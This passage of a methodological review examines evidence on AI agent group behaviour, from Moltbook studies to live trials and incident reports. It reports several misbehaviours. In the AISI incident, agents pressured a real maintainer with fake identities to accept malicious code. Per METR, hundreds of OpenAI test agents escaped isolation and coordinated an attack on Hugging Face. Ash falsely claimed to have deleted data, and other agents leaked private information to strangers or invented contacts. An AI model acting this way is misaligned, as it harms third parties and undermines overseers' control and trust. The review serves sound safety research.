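Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the reopening, and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no manual reconfiguration and returning before the human operators. This explanation contradicts both the cancellation of the keys and the claim that human-operated agents returned first. The shutdown can't test the method if either order of return counts as support for it.

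The closure alone may have produced the result. An account that posted before the breach and again within six hours of the reopening has a very long gap in its record, which makes its posting look irregular, while the many accounts that joined later have no such gap. Li reports a *p*-value below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the comparison, which rules out chance but none of these other explanations.

Basic facts about the event are also uncertain. The overall share of irregular accounts is 36.9% in this comparison but 54.8% elsewhere in the paper. The closing and reopening times in Li's methods section are about 68 hours apart, while another passage dates the closure a day later, which would make the gap 44 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues also recorded a burst of activity on 2 February, when the site should have been closed according to both versions. Li acknowledges working very quickly, with extensive help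 from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

A fault that stopped owners from posting by hand but left scheduled agents running would have been a much better test. The kinds of posts that stopped appearing during such a fault would probably have come from people.

### Six viral stories

Li then looked for the first post in each of six viral stories and checked the timing of the account behind it.

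| Story | Timing of the first account | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents claim to be conscious | Irregular | Human origin |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Human origin |
| Manifestos against humanity | Mixed (0.88) | Human origin, because such posts became 7 times rarer after the shutdown |
| Agents write about "my human" | Not classifiable | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
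| Secret languages | Not classifiable | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no story began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the first accounts could be classified. Of all the accounts Li classified, 15.3% were autonomous, so the chance that four drawn at random would include no autonomous account is about 51% (0.847⁴).

The decline after the shutdown is weak evidence too. Posts about "my human" also became nearly four times rarer, although Li does not attribute them to people. A joke can lose popularity even if nobody planted it, and the site's membership was changing quickly.

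More direct evidence comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who, according to Li, traced several of the most viral screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Li is right that the viral stories are poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Since people could post as agents, anyone who claims that agents founded a religion has to show that agents wrote the posts. But Li's analysis does not show that people wrote them. For most accounts, nobody outside Moltbook knows whether a person or an agent wrote the posts.

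### When the instructions change

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days to find out how much of the agents' behaviour came from the platform's instruction files. Agents fetch these files regularly and follow them as a checklist. The researchers dated six changes to the files using copies saved by the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, then compared activity before and after each change, usually over seven days on either side.

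| Date in 2026 | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | – | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | 90% of posts received a comment | 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | 32.9 actions on the first day | 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | 24,055 such posts a day | 4,167 |
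| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following | 12,176 posts a day | 31,629 |
| About 1 March | New checklist, including not to post just because time has passed | 33,868 posts a day | 17,616 |

They conclude that hard limits change behaviour immediately, while general advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. This is plausible, and it would matter to the firm because editing one shared file might change all its agents at once. However, they overstate how well their figures support this conclusion.

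On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. New agents had averaged about 29 comments on their first day before the change, and they averaged about 0.4 after it. A limit of 20 doesn't explain so large a fall, and commenting was collapsing across the whole site at the time, from a peak of 2.2 million comments a day around 5 February to fewer than 10,000 a day by 11 February. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts after the change, so Moltbook can hardly have enforced the three-post limit strictly.

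Something similar happened with the ban on cryptocurrency promotion. The number of such posts fell by 83%, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. This means that all other posts there fell by about 79%, although the ban didn't apply to them. Used as a rough comparison group, these other posts suggest that most of the drop would have happened without the ban.

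The March rewrite followed a surge in posting, and after the fall agents still made more posts per day than before 25 February. The rewrite also included an instruction to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed. The share of comments with upvotes then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly. This is a small response to an explicit instruction, but the researchers had only four days of data after the change.

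The files are still useful evidence about where some behaviour came from. Reporters quoted agents talking fondly about "my human", but Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a response to a prompt for a custom the agents had developed.

### Do agents reward and correct one another?

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds more social behaviour in nearly the same period. The study followed 148,000 accounts from 27 January to 28 February, treating all of them as autonomous agents, and reports that agents respond strongly to upvotes and enforce shared norms.

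To study rewards, Feng and colleagues found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of the agent's posts came later. This share was about 60% for the most popular agents and fell to about 35% for less popular ones. They conclude that upvotes encourage agents to post more. But the share would rise with the number of posts even if upvotes had no effect. If each post were equally likely to be the most upvoted, the expected share would be 33% for an agent with three posts and close to 50% for an agent with many. The remaining gap between 50% and 60% could arise because early posts had a larger audience, or because agents that kept posting had more time to become popular.

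They also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their stated persona after their most upvoted one. But the study also found that agents drift away from their personas as they continue to post, whether or not anyone rewards them. Separating the effect of upvotes from this drift requires a comparison with agents that had been active for equally long without a similarly popular post. Assigning upvotes at random would be even better. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that did this on a human platform, where one random upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

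The evidence on norms comes from a flood of automated posts that created digital tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints, for example that an agent's feed was "90% JSON blobs". Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, report no evidence that agents enforce norms, noting that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

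Different measures are a more likely explanation for the disagreement than different periods, since both studies cover February. Feng and colleagues selected posts that already discussed the flood and looked for complaints, while Zerhoudi and colleagues looked mainly at votes across the whole site. Some agents did complain, but there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 minting posts. Feng and colleagues also did not test whether complaints led to enforcement, which would require the offenders to stop or suffer some consequence.

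The two datasets give conflicting figures for the size of the surge in posts. Feng and colleagues count more than 356,000 minting posts on 9 February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report a peak of about 149,000 posts of any kind per day, on 11 and 12 February. Someone would have to compare the raw records to find out why the figures differ.

### Eight months instead of one

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), the longest study of Moltbook, analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 accounts from the platform's launch to 6 October. Many aggregate patterns resembled those on human platforms. For example, a few posts attracted most of the comments, and interest in a post faded at a similar rate.

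Upvotes were an exception. On Reddit, they grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grew with the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had about 6.2 times as many upvotes. The exponent stayed below 1 when the researchers accounted for downvotes, the author's popularity and the age of the post.

De Marzo and colleagues leave the cause of this open. The checklist included commenting but not upvoting for the first month, which may have made agents less inclined to upvote. But that alone would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions, and the exponent would still be 1.

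Studies also describe agents' conversations differently. *Interaction Theater* (2026) found that agents hardly ever replied to one another's comments, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that larger discussions usually contained such replies.

| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 10 February | A selection of comments | 93.8% replied directly to a post |
| *Interaction Theater* | 17 February | All comments collected | 95.0% replied directly to a post |
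| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | Discussions with at least one comment | 85.6% had no replies to comments |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | Discussions with 25 to 99 comments, excluding spam | 13.2% had no replies to comments |

Much of the difference between the last two rows must come from the measure, because a discussion with a single comment can't contain a reply to a comment. The period may also matter, since under the March checklist, agents were to respond first to activity on their own posts. Recalculating the 85.6% for discussions with at least 25 comments would show how much of the difference remains.

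The longer study also gives reason for caution about the others. Li, Feng and colleagues, and Zerhoudi and colleagues studied only the launch, when many owners were trying out a novelty. Weekly active accounts peaked at about 124,000 during that period and later fell by more than 90%, and some statistical patterns from the first weeks disappeared.

De Marzo and colleagues say they cannot fully verify the agents' autonomy, but think the volume of activity makes it implausible that people controlled individual interactions. That is a good argument against people typing most of the posts, but it doesn't rule out people running scripts. The researchers also had to exclude spam-flooded posts that held about half of the comments they had stored.

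### A platform with clearer authorship

Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, leaves less doubt about who writes the posts. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes how it worked soon after its launch in April 2023. A person created an account and described its character. The platform's language model then decided what the account posted, liked and followed, while the person watched.

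*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) uses this activity from April 2023 to May 2024, covering 32,000 active agents and 7 million English posts. At each step, the platform prompted an agent to choose from a list of actions, such as replying to a post or searching the web. People wrote only the agents' initial descriptions, or backstories, and 4,805 agents had none. Researchers can compare these agents with the others to estimate how much the backstory matters, which is very difficult on Moltbook, where owners' instructions are usually private.

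The comparison isn't randomised, however, and people who leave the backstory blank may also choose different names or lose interest sooner. The model may also have varied between agents, since *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers almost the same period, reports that Chirper.ai used a pool of models. Differences between agents or between months might therefore come from the model. Because Chirper.ai's agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, their results may not apply to the agents a firm would deploy now.

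### What a larger sample adds

Large samples are useful for measuring rare behaviour. Downvotes, which appeared on 0.016% of comments, would probably never have occurred in a simulated town of ten agents. A platform can also reveal behaviour that researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as large-scale token minting and the complaints about it.

Moltbook's 185,000 accounts shared one site and one set of instruction files, and they read one another's posts, so they count as a single independent run for claims about groups. Collecting more posts also doesn't reveal who wrote them. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) defines an agent account as one whose posts come from an agent rather than a person, but a definition can't establish that the accounts in the data fit it. Unless researchers know who wrote the posts, they can safely describe only the behaviour of accounts on Moltbook, not that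 of agents. They would also need the instructions to tell whether a behaviour was spontaneous, and a comparison group to say what caused it.

Researchers can also learn more when they know what an agent had read. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki in June 2026 to help one another pass a timed test. The wiki's records preserve what each agent could see before it wrote, so the researchers could test whether agents copied it. Simple copying rules reproduced much of the group's behaviour.

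The firm is in a much better position than someone studying Moltbook. For every message in its invoice thread, it can record whether a person or an agent wrote it, which version of the instructions the agent had, and which earlier messages the agent could see. If approvals of faulty invoices suddenly rise, it can check whether the agents had started to copy one another or whether someone had just edited their instructions.

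## What have live trials and accidents shown, and at what cost?

In a live trial, unlike on Moltbook, researchers can usually tell who wrote each message. The people involved can also change tactics, which a script cannot do. But the agents' mistakes can affect people outside the trial.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports sixteen cases, including five in which the agents mostly resisted. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual computer, with files, a long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Its owner configured it, but other people could also write to it. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

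The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash sent 124 records, mostly of emails that had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused when a stranger asked for the social security number in an email, so it would have passed a scripted test with only that direct request. But it disclosed the number when the stranger asked for the whole email.

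The clearest case of emotional pressure began with a real mistake by Ash, which had published a post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained in the public channel. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name, but Alex rejected this and every later offer as insufficient. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files, showed Alex what it had removed, and eventually agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete its entire memory file, though it had first offered to. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told it that this was Ash's server, and Ash agreed to stay.

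Alex could use whatever Ash had just said. For example, Ash claimed that the record was gone, but a second researcher noticed that the names were still in its current conversation. Each such slip became another reason not to trust Ash. A fixed script like the one in *MedPRESS* can't be used to exploit a slip that its author did not foresee.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Ash gave in because developers train models to be helpful and to respond to distress. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, rejected a stranger who claimed to be their real owner, and Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to Ash having done something wrong. But Ash ran on Kimi and the other two on Claude, and the stranger wrote by email and wanted something quite different. To test the explanation, researchers would have to make the same complaint to copies of one agent, only some of which had published the names.

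Doug and Mira also made the correct decision for a poor reason. The stranger had said that an impostor controlled their owner's Discord account, and they checked this by asking that same account. The reply was no, and they congratulated each other on their vigilance. A benchmark that scores only the refusal would have counted two successes.

In another case, discussion between the agents was more useful. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the request followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying. Although both ran on the same model, testing one would have been a poor guide to how the other behaved, and testing either alone would have missed the warning.

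None of this provides a failure rate. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate one and did not document every failed attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded in a new private conversation, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempts. The participants were AI researchers whom the organisers had encouraged to attack the agents. Most sales managers would be less inventive than these researchers, but they would have more to gain from getting an invoice approved.

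### A shop with persuasive customers

Anthropic began a much longer trial in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It followed Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which agents run simulated vending machine businesses, and was meant to test how an agent would manage a real one. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and messaged its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack.

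Even this trial was partly staged. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. But the customers were real, and they quickly learned that they could talk Claudius into discounts. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the test had ended at the announcement, Claudius would have appeared to have learned from the criticism.

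The shop lost money in this phase. Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, though Claudius's discovery that it had been misinformed about parts of the set-up may have contributed.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius now ran on newer Claude models, had better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. These changes overlapped, so the profit figures can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks the mandatory checks were among the most effective changes. It also says employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals,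 so a change in customers' behaviour may explain part of the improvement.

The manager's results show how misleading a single measure can be. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, each of which cost the shop the entire sale. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

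Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and neither agent objected until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The firm should expect the same difficulty if it uses a second copy of its invoice agent to check the first.

Customers used kinds of pressure that a benchmark probably would not include. One employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a certain name for the manager, and Claudius believed it without evidence. After a further suggestion, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive, and Anthropic's overseers had to step in.

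As the employees lost interest in such tricks, Anthropic handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found their own ways to get free goods. A trial that runs for months therefore also has to track whether people are still testing the agent, because its record improves when they stop, even if it behaves no better.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Its customers are members of the public, who are probably more typical shoppers than the AI company staff in the earlier office trials.

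### Months in a shared chat

The AI Village tests agents on a wider range of tasks. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers gave 19 models a total of 16 goals between April and December 2025, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a newsletter. Each agent had its own computer and internet access, and they shared a group chat. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity while people helped them in the chat.

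AI Digest compares agents from the start and end of the year. The spring models invented contact lists and abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, while the winter models stayed on task and recovered from setbacks. Better models are a likely reason for the difference, but the goals also changed. The organisers could separate the two effects by giving an old and a new model the same goal in the same month. The charity total also doesn't measure what the agents would have raised without help.

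A live setting can be a stricter test than a simulation when an agent invents the contact list for a fundraising campaign. A simulated email tool might accept any address, so the agent could appear to have worked diligently. In a real campaign, emails to invented contacts would bring in no donations.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents open internet access and tested whether they could solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI did not intend this as a trial with the public, but according to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

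In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. The agent had, in effect, built a false majority like the one in Asch's experiments. A benchmark that measures only how an agent responds to pressure would not have tested whether it puts pressure on people.

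Overall, 8.2% of runs included an unsanctioned action. At that rate, the chance of seeing no such action in ten independent runs is (112/122)¹⁰, or about 43%. This chance depends heavily on the model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance that ten runs would show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 75% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | – |
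| All | 122 | 10 | 43% |

The five other models had about nine runs each on average, so their clean record says little about them.

The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI says most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. When incidents cluster like this, a small batch of runs is even more likely to miss them than the 43% suggests.

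The maintainer and the software project were real, but the test was artificial in other ways. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and it says the models are not commercially available in that form. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The error can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told them not to deceive people.

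AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world, so evaluation awareness complicates even a test with real victims. An agent that thought the maintainer was fictional would still be dangerous, but the remedy might be different.

The 8.2% therefore can't serve as an estimate for the firm's invoice agent, which would run with its filters on and have an easier task. It is more useful as a warning about small trials, since a ten-week trial could easily miss something an agent does in one week out of twelve.

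### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In the same month, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident also provides evidence about group behaviour on an unusually large scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated anyway, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

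The 700 agents were about 58% of those that communicated but at most a few per cent of all those launched, so how cooperative the agents seem depends on the comparison group. Of the 533 agents that were active on the shared message board as the attack began and had been there for at least four hours, over 90% quickly joined in, although METR notes that some may have taken part only briefly. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

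The 90% doesn't measure the influence of the group alone. Agents usually started looking for a way around the test because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. So most of the agents that reached the board were already stuck, and might have been readier to break the rules even on their own. Isolating the group's influence would require comparing them with agents that had equally impossible tasks but no contact with others.

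METR has better evidence that the group mattered in other ways. Some agents risked ruining their own chances by running experiments to get information for the rest. METR thinks this let the group do things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. Agents also divided up the work. In a random sample of 30, nine had at some point received assignments that came from a single coordinator. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little left to lose. In their reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but said it would help the group or their "peers".

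A test of one agent would have had no coordinator, recruiters or peers. But for claims about groups, the whole incident counts as one observation. The investigators could not rerun it because they had no access to the main model. There was far too much material for them to read, and they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from removals disclosed in the report.

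### How much is one case worth?

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". Some people thought she had invented a word, but she may simply have named the water and then the bird, and nobody could tell which without a count of all the other pairs of signs she made. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences, later studied recordings and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted many of the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers are repeating these mistakes by relying on anecdotes and reading human motives into them.

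*Agents of Chaos* contains a close parallel to Nim. An owner believed that two agents were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages to write more. Shapira and colleagues later instructed two agents to keep answering each other, and that conversation lasted at least nine days. Endless conversation was a real risk, but neither case showed the spontaneous behaviour that the owner thought he had seen.

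Their reply to the general objection is that one counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability, as in computer security. This is close to Mook's defence of laboratory experiments. The argument is strong when the claim is about an outcome. Whether Washoe's signs count as language depends on how they are interpreted, but an agent that sends a bank account number to a stranger has disclosed it, whatever the agent "meant".

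Claims about motives need more than one case. Logs can show that an agent created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, but whether it intended to deceive a real person depends on whether it believed it was dealing with one. Even claims about outcomes need a record that doesn't come from the agent. The agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret email, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox.

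Little of the earlier evidence came from realistic settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and found that none had high external validity. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. They also note that researchers tend to remember striking positive results, so the 19 studies probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

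The review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the incidents of July 2026. Those incidents involved real targets, which most of the earlier studies lacked. But they were not experiments, so they include no comparison that would identify a cause.

### People who never agreed to take part

The twenty researchers in *Agents of Chaos* volunteered, and the employees in Anthropic's office knew that an agent ran the shop, but the software maintainer had not agreed to take part. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It had considered the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It has since contacted the people affected and now plans to restrict internet access and monitor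 such tests while they run.

A trial among volunteers can also harm people outside it. Shortly after the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that someone was dangerous and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its entire contact list within minutes. The researcher had invented the dangerous person, so the message couldn't ruin a real reputation, but the recipients still had to deal with an alarming email. Shapira and colleagues took a similar precaution with Jarvis, giving it a fictional owner with a fictional bank account. Researchers can use invented data to show that an agent leaks private information without exposing a real person's information.

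Some researchers hide the experiment from the people in it. From late 2024 to early 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models in Change My View, a Reddit community where members invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts appeared to belong to people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the team first used a model to guess the member's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

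The researchers reported in a draft paper that their AI-written comments changed members' minds three to six times as often as human comments. The moderators told the community about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish.

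Secrecy had a scientific purpose. People who know they are arguing with a machine may respond differently, and members who had agreed to a persuasion study might have been on their guard. But the design also made the result hard to interpret. An invented history of trauma can persuade people who would reject the same argument from a stranger without that history, so the figure may partly measure the effect of false biographies. Because the paper never went through peer review, science gained very little from the burden the experiment placed on members.

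Less intrusive designs were available. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used posts from the same community to study persuasion without experimenting on its members. Researchers can also recruit people who know they are in a study and withhold only one detail, as Ju and Aral did by not telling participants what kind of partner they had.

Recruiting volunteers works for studies of writing advertisements, but less well for studies of agents that attack or deceive people, because volunteers who expect an attack are no longer typical victims. Uuk and colleagues therefore suspect that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous behaviour. For example, to measure how often agents can pressure software maintainers into accepting malicious code, researchers would have to let the agents try it on maintainers who had not been warned.

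## How can a study keep control inside a realistic setting?

Most of the studies so far offered either a realistic setting or a clear comparison, but not both. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) see the same split among environments for testing agents. Realistic benchmarks record whether an agent succeeded but make its behaviour hard to interpret, while abstract ones isolate a single ability but omit most of the complexity of real tasks. Cherep and colleagues propose making controlled changes inside realistic environments and observing which parts of an agent's behaviour stay constant.

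The position paper by Cherep and colleagues presents no new data, but it describes a tool they built earlier. The tool sits between an agent and a shopping website and edits pages before the agent sees them, so the same page can appear with a different price, a different rating or an added nudge (a small change in presentation that steers choices). Since nothing else on the page changes, a researcher can attribute a different purchase to the edit. Cherep and colleagues report that agents were far more sensitive than people to all of these changes. The firm could use the same method on its message thread, changing only the number of approvals the agent sees.

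This kind of test can also distinguish agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each stop all twenty faulty invoices. One checks for a purchase order, while the other holds every invoice from a new supplier, and all twenty happen to come from new suppliers. If the firm changes only the supplier's name to a familiar one, the first agent still stops the invoice and the second pays it. In Cherep and colleagues' terms, the success rate did not *identify* the agents' strategies, because different strategies could produce the same score.

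Some changes to the scenario should alter the agent's behaviour. The firm wants the agent's decision to stay the same when the manager is annoyed, but to change when the purchase order is missing. It should therefore write down in advance which changes should affect the decision.

### Is the trade-off fixed?

Control can mean holding everything else fixed or assigning conditions at random. Both are ways to trace an effect to its cause. If a coin toss decides which threads show two approvals, then late payments, angry managers and long messages will still vary, but on average they will be equally common in both conditions.

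Random assignment leaves some variation in place, which makes results noisier. If this variation doubles the standard deviation of the outcome, the study needs four times as many independent runs for the same precision. Part of the trade-off between realism and control therefore depends on the study's budget.

In *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) accepts that tighter control may reduce realism within a single study, but argues that the two support each other across a research programme. Control makes results more reliable and realism makes them apply more broadly, so researchers gain more from each when they also have the other. This argument is convincing, provided that researchers run both controlled and realistic studies and compare them.

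Some conflicts between realism and control remain even with a larger budget. A researcher can't randomly assign a real supplier to go bankrupt, and an agent under test may behave differently if it notices the intervention.

### Randomising in a live setting

Economists have terms for experiments that fall between the laboratory and ordinary life. *Field Experiments* (Harrison and List, 2004) compares experiments by their participants, the information participants bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the environment. It distinguishes four types, which the teaching page *Types of experiments* describes as points on a spectrum.

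| Type | People and task | Do people know about the study? | Version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | Usually students, with an abstract task | Yes | Students and an agent accept or reject numbered cards |
| Artefactual field experiment | People from the target group, with an abstract task | Yes | Accountants do the same |
| Framed field experiment | People from the target group, with realistic goods, tasks or information | Yes | Accountants and an agent process invoices in a trial |
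| Natural field experiment | People from the target group, doing what they normally do | No | The agent's settings vary at random during ordinary work |

In a natural field experiment the researcher assigns the conditions, whereas in a natural experiment an outside event does.

Harrison and List object to the idea that field experiments are just laboratory experiments with less control. An abstract task may look well controlled, but if participants find it strange, the strangeness can influence them. Al-Ubaydli and List (2015), in *Do Natural Field Experiments Afford Researchers More or Less Control*, add that laboratory researchers can manipulate conditions only for people who agree to take part. If the firm tests its agent only with volunteers, it may never find out how employees who dislike the agent would treat it. Agents don't refuse to participate, but the model may still detect a study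 that is hidden from the staff.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used random assignment in a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let agents trade their belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. The employees later met to exchange the goods. Because they knew about the market but not how it varied, the design is closest to a framed field experiment.

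Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people, goods and instructions. All agents in two of the markets ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent built on Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, and participants didn't know which one until they had completed a survey.

| Outcome | Estimated difference with Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
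|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received by the seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid by the buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price differences are fairly large compared with the median sale price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. But the evidence on prices is weaker than the evidence on the number of deals, because only completed deals have prices, and those deals were not assigned at random. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

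The main weakness of this design is that participants in a market affect one another. When a seller gets two dollars more, the buyer pays two dollars more, so Anthropic could not give everyone this advantage by giving everyone Opus. An Opus agent may also make its extra deals by reaching a seller before a Haiku agent does. The real all-Opus market produced 186 deals, while the other three produced 596, or about 199 each. One of those three was also all-Opus, so these totals don't fully separate the two kinds of market, but they give no sign that better agents increase total trade. Measuring the effect of giving everyone a better agent requires comparing whole markets, and Anthropic had only two of each kind.

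Anthropic also says that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. With so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference. The fairness ratings support Anthropic's claim better, since they averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale.

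Some participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively, but these instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. This may also be because the participants were colleagues in a friendly market, and strangers with more at stake might respond differently.

### Building a market that can start again

A simulated market is much easier to repeat than a study in which employees bring their belongings to the office. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Microsoft. Some agents shop for customers, and others represent restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. Researchers can reset the market, change one factor and run it again. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses,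 and each experiment consists of five independent runs.

Bansal and colleagues calculate how much each customer gains from a purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of getting everything the customer asked for, *F* is 1 if the purchase includes all of it and 0 if it does not, and *P* is the price. They set *V* to twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose those items cost $20 on average, so *V* is $40. A complete order for $18 gives the customer a gain of $22. If the restaurant has everything except the requested outdoor seating, the customer loses $18.

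Experiments in this market revealed several biases:

- **Order of offers:** Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third.
- **Order of search results:** The most capable models had almost no preference, but Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical restaurants 57% of the time and the third of three contractors 67% of the time.
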